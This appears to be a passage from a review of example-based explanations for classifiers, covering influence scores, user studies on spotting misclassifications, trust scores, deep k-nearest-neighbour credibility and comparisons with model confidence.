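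| Prediction | More experienced: reported | More experienced: counted | Less experienced: reported | Less experienced: counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88% | 16 of 16 | 87% | 15 of 17 |
| Wrong | 88% | 14 of 16 | 67% | 12 of 17 |
| Ambiguous | 69% | 11 of 16 | 73% | 13 of 17 |

By the counts, 31 of the 33 participants found the explanation of the correct prediction helpful, compared with 26 for the wrong prediction and 24 for the ambiguous one. The study used only one prediction of each kind, so the decline could be due to the particular pictures. The percentages reported for the less experienced group fit 15 people better than 17, so some answers may be missing from them.

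Participants disagreed more about the individual groups. For the wrong prediction, 88 per cent of the more experienced participants found "support" useful and 63 per cent found "oppose" useful. Among the less experienced, 80 per cent found each useful.

Nematov and colleagues did not show participants another method's explanations, because AIDE shows so much more that participants would have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. The questions also asked for opinions and did not test whether participants could detect an error, so the study can't show that four groups work better than one list. AIDE has been tried only on two-class problems. With more classes, a system could put all the other labels into one group, which would mix different rivals, or make separate groups for each rival, which would give the user much more to read.

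### From an error to its cause

Long before AIDE, Kabra, Robie and Branson (2015), in *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors*, used training examples to decide how to repair a classifier. Their score measures how the prediction for a test input $x$ would change if a training example $x'$ had one label instead of the other:

$$J(x' \to x) = \mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid x' \text{ labelled } 1] - \mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid x' \text{ labelled } 0]$$

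Here $h(x)$ is the predicted class, and the average is over all the classifiers that training could reasonably produce. The score is computed without a label for the test input, so there is no need to choose between the predicted and the true label.

Training new classifiers for every example would take too long, so Kabra and colleagues train many classifiers on random subsets of the data and measure the fraction $D$ that give the two inputs different classes. $J$ is then approximately $1 - 2D$. If 90% of the classifiers put both inputs in the same class, $J$ is about 0.8, and if only half do, it is about zero.

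When a prediction is wrong or ambiguous, the most influential training examples suggest one of three causes. If their labels are wrong or inconsistent, label noise probably caused the error. If no example has much influence, the training set probably lacks anything like the test input. If many correctly labelled examples of both classes are influential, the classifier may lack a feature that would tell the classes apart. In that case the mix of labels is the useful part of the explanation, and a method that showed only examples from the predicted class would hide it. The mix is not evidence that a better feature exists, because some classes overlap whatever features the classifier uses.

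Kabra and colleagues tested their choice of neighbours by changing those neighbours' labels. This affected the prediction much more than changing the labels of random training examples or of those nearest by simple distance. In an interactive system for recognising behaviour, the method also helped a user find and remove wrong labels, which greatly improved the classifier.

A developer with hundreds of errors can't read a list of training examples for each one, but can group errors that have similar causes. Influence embeddings represent each input as a short vector, and the dot product of two vectors approximates the influence score between their inputs. Test inputs with similar vectors get similar scores from every training example, so a standard clustering algorithm can group them using their vectors.

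In 2023, researchers applied this to a ResNet-18 and looked for groups of at least 25 ImageNet pictures on which its accuracy was 40 per cent or less. They found 25 such groups, containing 954 pictures. One consisted mostly of sidewinders, many of which the network had mistaken for horned vipers, and the strongest opposers of the true label were horned vipers. Another group combined vine snakes with analogue clocks, and its strongest opposers all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a snake. Examples from other classes were the most informative here because they pulled the network towards the wrong answers. However, the researchers took these opposers from the test pictures, so they show what kind of picture conflicts with the true label, not which training pictures caused the errors.

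They also grouped the errors of a news classifier. Nine groups covered 438 of its 475 errors, and in more than half of all errors the classifier confused business with science and technology. One typical article reported a computer-chip maker's profits. Its recorded label was science and technology, but "business" is also a reasonable answer.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures and compares the influential training examples for one correct and one incorrect answer. The examples for the correct answer matched the relevant part of the picture, while those for the incorrect answer matched something conspicuous connected with the mistake. As with the fish, the examples for the incorrect answer made sense as causes of the error and would have looked wrong only to someone who expected them to support the right answer.

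### When examples make errors look right

Most studies of how people respond to examples use nearest neighbours from the predicted class instead of examples chosen by influence scores. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments with 349 people who judged a classifier's decisions. In both, people who saw similar training examples rated its misclassifications as more correct. Kenny, Ford, Quinn and Keane (2021) found the same for handwritten digits. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) reports that the participants in that work still recognised the errors as errors, and that the examples didn't change their ratings of correct classifications.

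This effect isn't necessarily harmful. If a 6 resembles several training 5s, a person who sees those 5s may reasonably find the mistake more forgivable. The effect is more dangerous when people can't judge the answer for themselves.

Ford and Keane tested this with 96 English speakers, who judged familiar digits and digits in the Indian script Kannada. For each script, participants saw 12 correct and 9 incorrect classifications, each with three neighbours, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with the classification. They identified 77 per cent of the errors with familiar digits but only 43 per cent with Kannada ones. For correct classifications, the figures were almost 100 and 90 per cent. These percentages appear to leave out the undecided ratings of 3. The average rating of errors was 2.15 for familiar digits and 3.15 for Kannada, so on average people were slightly inclined to accept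 the Kannada errors.

That study shows that examples don't make up for missing knowledge. But everyone in it saw examples, so it doesn't show whether they made the Kannada errors easier or harder to spot, and it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the explanations did not improve accuracy.

High confidence may make people rely more on wrong predictions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues in which people relied too much on a confident but wrong system, especially when it gave examples rather than important features or rules. The paper also mentions an income-prediction study in which examples helped people when the system was right, while feature-based explanations tended to increase reliance on wrong predictions. Which kind of explanation misleads people more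 seems to depend on the task.

Examples of the true class can also improve users' opinions of a system after it fails. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website that tries to recognise what people draw. Normative explanations showed other drawings of the intended object, and comparative explanations showed similar drawings of other objects. When recognition failed, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve opinions, possibly because they exposed the system's limitations. A lower opinion after a failure may be better if the aim is for users to judge the system accurately.

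### Typical examples instead of close ones

Typical examples of the predicted class can help people notice errors. But when a model mistakes one digit for another, a nearest-neighbour search finds the members of the wrong class that look most like the test image, and these are often atypical.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, made an average image for each class from the median value of each pixel. They identified the regions that mattered most for the class and chose the three training images closest to the average image in those regions. They compared these examples with ordinary neighbours in a study in which 98 people judged 36 Kannada classifications, half of them wrong.

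| Measure | Ordinary neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong classifications (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct classifications (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of right judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per item | 15.68 | 12.93 |

The typical examples made people more sceptical of errors without making them doubt correct classifications. The effect was small, and trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups. Both groups found the examples less helpful for wrong classifications than for correct ones.

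The formula that ranks the images compares each one with the class average and doesn't use the test image. If it ranks a whole class, as the paper describes, it returns the same three images for every input with that predicted class. Sui and colleagues criticised the representer method for the same behaviour. A list can evidently help people judge a prediction while containing almost no information about what caused that prediction.

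### Showing the other likely classes

Many bird species look so similar that even a typical example of the wrong one can seem to match. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore showed people the nearest training picture from each of the model's five most likely classes. A comparison group saw five neighbours from the predicted class only.

The 60 participants had no special knowledge of birds. Each saw 30 photographs with a predicted species and decided whether to accept each prediction. The researchers drew the photographs from 300 that the model had classified correctly and 300 that it had misclassified.

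| Measure | Predicted class only (33 people) | Five likely classes (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| All decisions right | 54.55% | 64.58% |

People who saw only the predicted species accepted more than three quarters of the errors. The wider list made people more suspicious in general, but it also helped them tell errors from correct predictions. The gap between how often they accepted correct and wrong predictions grew from 13 to 29 percentage points, which general suspicion alone would not explain.

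Whether the wider list helps in practice depends on how often the model is wrong. About half of the predictions in the experiment were errors, but the model's accuracy on the full test set was 88.6 per cent. If people behaved the same way at that accuracy, those shown the wider list would catch about three more errors in every hundred predictions than those shown only the predicted class, but would also reject about ten more correct predictions. They would be right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for those shown only the predicted class and 89 per cent for someone who accepted every prediction. The wider list would still be worthwhile if missing an error were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct prediction.

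By the same calculation, people make more correct decisions with the wider list when more than about 29 per cent of the predictions are wrong. For a calibrated model, this means a confidence below about 0.71. A system could therefore show examples from several classes only when the model is unsure, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test this and people might judge uncertain cases differently. When the model was confident but wrong, people would still see examples from the predicted class alone, and people in this study found it hardest to spot errors with those lists.

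## Can an example from another class serve as a warning of error?

A training example from another class can be a sign that a prediction is wrong, but the model's confidence is usually a better one. The labels of similar training examples should help most when the model is confident and nearly all of those examples have a different label from the one it predicted. Readers can't see these cases if an explanation shows only examples from the predicted class.

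### A broken explanation or a useful one?

Hanawa and colleagues treat class mismatch as a failure that may lead users to distrust an accurate model. A user can't tell whether the explanation method or the classifier is at fault, and may well blame the classifier. If the classifier is usually right, most of the predictions the user then distrusts will probably be correct.

Sarvmaili and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the deer that HD-Explain returned for a misclassified bird. They read the mismatch as a sign of low confidence and a possible error, and they consider it a weakness that influence functions and TracIn returned only examples from the wrongly predicted class. The best argument for their view is that examples whose labels always match the prediction can't help anyone find an error, because they match whether the prediction is right or wrong.

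The two groups have different purposes. Hanawa and colleagues use the class test to check plausibility, meaning whether an explanation convinces users, and they test faithfulness separately. They also cite a report that similar examples give people more confidence in predictions than a list of important features does. The added confidence is an advantage only when the predictions are right. Sarvmaili and colleagues want the examples to show when users should have less confidence in a prediction.

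The evidence that an example from another class can warn of an error is weak, because it doesn't include a count of how often such mismatches coincide with errors. Mismatches also occur when predictions are correct but uncertain, and these would be false alarms. If a mismatch only reflects low confidence, a system could display the confidence instead.

### How many mismatches mark an error?

Suppose a mismatch appears for 60 per cent of wrong predictions and 10 per cent of correct ones. These rates are assumed, not measured. If 5 per cent of 1,000 predictions are wrong, 30 of the 50 errors have a mismatch, but so do 95 of the 950 correct predictions. Only 24 per cent of the mismatches mark an error. The result depends heavily on how often the model is wrong:

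| Error rate | Errors with a mismatch | Correct predictions with a mismatch | Share of mismatches that mark an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 6% |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 60% |

At an error rate of 5 per cent, a user who distrusted every mismatched prediction would doubt roughly three correct predictions for each error caught, which supports Hanawa and colleagues' worry. A mismatch is still informative because it raises the chance of an error from 5 to 24 per cent, while a matching label lowers it to about 2 per cent.

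But all of that information may already be in the model's confidence. In this second invented example, the mismatch rate depends only on confidence:

| Confidence | Predictions | Errors | Mismatch rate | Mismatches | Share that mark an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 900 | 18 | 5% | 45 | 2% |
| 0.68 | 100 | 32 | 80% | 80 | 32% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 12.5% | 125 | 21% |

Overall, 53 per cent of the errors and 10 per cent of the correct predictions have a mismatch, much as in the first example. Yet within each group, a mismatch doesn't change the chance of an error. A person would find 32 errors by checking the 100 less confident predictions, but about 27 by checking all 125 mismatches.

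Similarly, where classes overlap and the model has the probabilities right, a close neighbour's label is another random draw from those probabilities, so it adds no information. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) prove a related result. If the confidence equals the chance of being right for every input, no other score separates correct predictions from errors better. Neighbours can therefore help only where the confidence ranks some inputs wrongly. For example, the model might confidently call a clear picture of a dog a cat, although the nearest training pictures are all dogs.

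### Comparing labels across layers

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, turned neighbours' labels into a measure of trust. At each layer of a network, their method finds the 75 training examples whose values are closest to the test input's. For each possible label $j$, it counts the neighbours with a different label, over all layers:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \text{number of neighbours whose label is not } j$$

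Some disagreement is normal, especially in the early layers, so the researchers compute the same count for several hundred labelled examples that the network did not train on. The score for label $j$ is the share of these examples whose count is at least as high as $\alpha(x, j)$. The method predicts the label with the highest score, and the researchers call that score the prediction's credibility.

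Suppose a network has four layers, and a photograph's 300 neighbours across those layers are 270 cats, 20 dogs and 10 frogs. For the prediction "cat", 30 neighbours are from other classes. If 60 of 750 held-out examples have 30 or more neighbours from classes other than their own, the credibility of "cat" is 60/750, or 0.08. Although nine in ten of the photograph's neighbours are cats, the credibility is low because most held-out examples have fewer neighbours from other classes.

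Credibility was low for pictures unlike the training data. When a digit classifier was shown pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6 per cent and ordinary confidence averaged 33 per cent. These averages are hard to compare, because credibility is a rank among ordinary inputs and confidence is meant to be a probability. On normal test images, confidence followed accuracy more closely than credibility did. The researchers point out that nearly all the confidence values were above 0.8, whereas credibility varied more on harder datasets.

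The accuracy figures are better evidence that neighbours can reveal errors. On photographs of house numbers, the neighbour method was right 90.9 per cent of the time and the network alone 90.6 per cent. If both figures come from the same images, the network was wrong more than half the time when the two predictions differed. A single mismatched example is usually much weaker evidence. In the first base-rate example, its label is the true one at most 88.5 per cent of the time, while the model is right 95 per cent of the time.

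### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use distances instead of counts:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example. If the model predicts "cat" when the nearest cat is 2.0 away and the nearest dog is 1.5 away, the trust score is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. Any score below 1 means the nearest training example has a label other than the predicted class, so a nearest-neighbour explanation would fail the class test. The score also measures how much closer the other class is, with 0.98 being nearly a tie and 0.3 meaning the other class is much closer.

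Before measuring distances, the method can discard the examples in the sparsest regions of each class, since these may be outliers. On five small datasets with relatively few input features, the trust score found errors better than confidence did for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. In a test on handwritten digits, the advantage shrank as the network became more accurate. With larger image networks, the trust score did little or no better than confidence on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and the researchers call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative.

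A theorem about the trust score shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high enough score means that the model agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low enough score means that it disagrees. The score can therefore identify unreasonable predictions, but not the errors that even the best classifier makes where classes overlap.

### Recent comparisons with confidence

Comparisons from 2026 mostly favour plain confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested five ImageNet classifiers on corrupted photographs, unusually difficult photographs, and drawings and other renditions. For three of the networks, the table gives the average chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct prediction. CANARY, their own method, combines confidence with a distance.

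| Network | Confidence | Trust score | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8262 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8357 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8073 | 0.8406 |

Across all five networks, the trust score matched or beat confidence on this measure in only 17 of 385 comparisons. It did so in only 130 on the researchers' main measure, which tracks the errors that remain as a system accepts more predictions.

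Shin and Kim argue that the last layer extracts most of the information that separates the classes, so confidence already contains it. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of the whole training set improved their results by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with confidence.

CANARY therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest correctly classified training example of the predicted class. It matched or beat confidence in 379 of the 385 comparisons, although the gains were small. CANARY adds to confidence a measure of how unusual the input is for the predicted class, without using examples from other classes to judge the prediction.

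Adding a distance can also make error detection worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each test image lay from the centre of its predicted class. On the same kind of ranking test, confidence scored 0.923, distance scored 0.822, and a combination of confidence, distance and entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) scored 0.881. The 5,000 most trusted predictions included 8 errors when ranked by confidence and 34 when ranked by the combination. The experiment used one training run, and distance to a class centre is a cruder measure than the trust score.

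One of Heng and Soh's scores compares an input's distance to training examples that the model classified correctly with its distance to those it misclassified. A nearby example counts as a warning if the model got it wrong, whatever its class. They report that their methods beat earlier ones on images and text, including when the inputs differ from the training data. But this score needs enough misclassified training examples, and a network that has memorised its training set misclassifies almost none of it.

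### When neighbours mislead

A mismatch may have nothing to do with the test input. For the small MNIST network of Hanawa and colleagues, influence functions produced so many mismatches that at most about one in 45 could have accompanied a wrong prediction. The few training examples with very large gradients probably caused this.

The gradient cosine has the opposite problem, because its top example almost always comes from the predicted class, whether or not the prediction is correct. Feature similarity doesn't use labels, so the labels of the nearest examples are better evidence of whether the prediction is correct.

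Wrong training labels can cause false alarms even when examples are chosen by feature similarity. Suppose the nearest correctly labelled cat is 2.0 away from a cat photograph, a cat labelled "dog" is 1.6 away and the nearest real dog is 5.0 away. The trust score for "cat" is 0.8, which looks like a warning. Discarding outliers first would probably remove the mislabelled cat, because it lies far from the other pictures labelled "dog", and the score would rise to 2.5. This step may not help when many similar pictures have the same wrong label. Jiang and colleagues skipped it on their larger image datasets to save time.

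Wrong labels are also harder to find between similar classes. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) reports an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.83 for using neighbours to find random label errors, but 0.51 for errors between closely related classes, where a mismatch is already ambiguous.

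Sometimes the neighbours' label is correct and the test label is wrong. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images whose predicted label had high credibility but differed from the recorded one. They found a handwritten 4 labelled "9" and a house-number 5 labelled "1". A benchmark would count correct predictions for these images as errors.

A warning would be most valuable when the model is confident but wrong. *NObSP* (2026) defines neighbourhood purity as the share of neighbours with the predicted label, and suggests that high confidence with low purity may indicate overconfidence. But confident errors are rare. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), the model classified about 600 images per run with a confidence of at least 0.90 and got only 15 of them wrong. At the mismatch rates assumed earlier, a warning would flag 9 of the 15 errors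 and nearly 60 correct predictions.

Neighbours give no warning when they belong to the class the model wrongly predicted, as they probably would for the jay mistaken for a heron. If the nearest heron is 1.0 away and the nearest jay 3.0 away, the trust score for "heron" is 3, which looks reassuring. Shin and Kim acknowledge the same weakness in CANARY, which can't detect an error when the input looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

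Papernot and McDaniel also produced such agreement deliberately, by altering test images so that their first-layer values matched those of an image from another class. This fooled their method on 19.6 per cent of the handwritten digits and 70 per cent of the house numbers, although many of the altered images looked ambiguous to people.

### What a filter would hide

A system could avoid class mismatch by searching only within the predicted class. Papernot and McDaniel did this to explain why an ImageNet network predicted "basketball" for a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. The ten nearest pictures in that class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest pictures in the racket class all showed white tennis players against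 green backgrounds.

The researchers suggest that the ball, and not only the skin colour of the person in the picture, contributed to the first prediction. But their lists can't show whether pictures from another class were closer. If they were, the last layer's boundary between the classes may be badly placed. If basketball pictures were the closest, the network's features probably don't separate the two sports well. More training data might help in either case, but adjusting only the last layer would be much less likely to fix the second problem.

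The same loss occurs when a model classifies a clear picture of a dog as a cat and the 40 nearest training pictures are all dogs. A filtered explanation would skip them and show five cats, starting with the picture ranked 41st. The user would see five matching labels and no sign that the nearest examples contradicted the prediction. If the system also displayed each picture's rank among all the training examples, the user could see how many nearer pictures it had skipped to find a cat.
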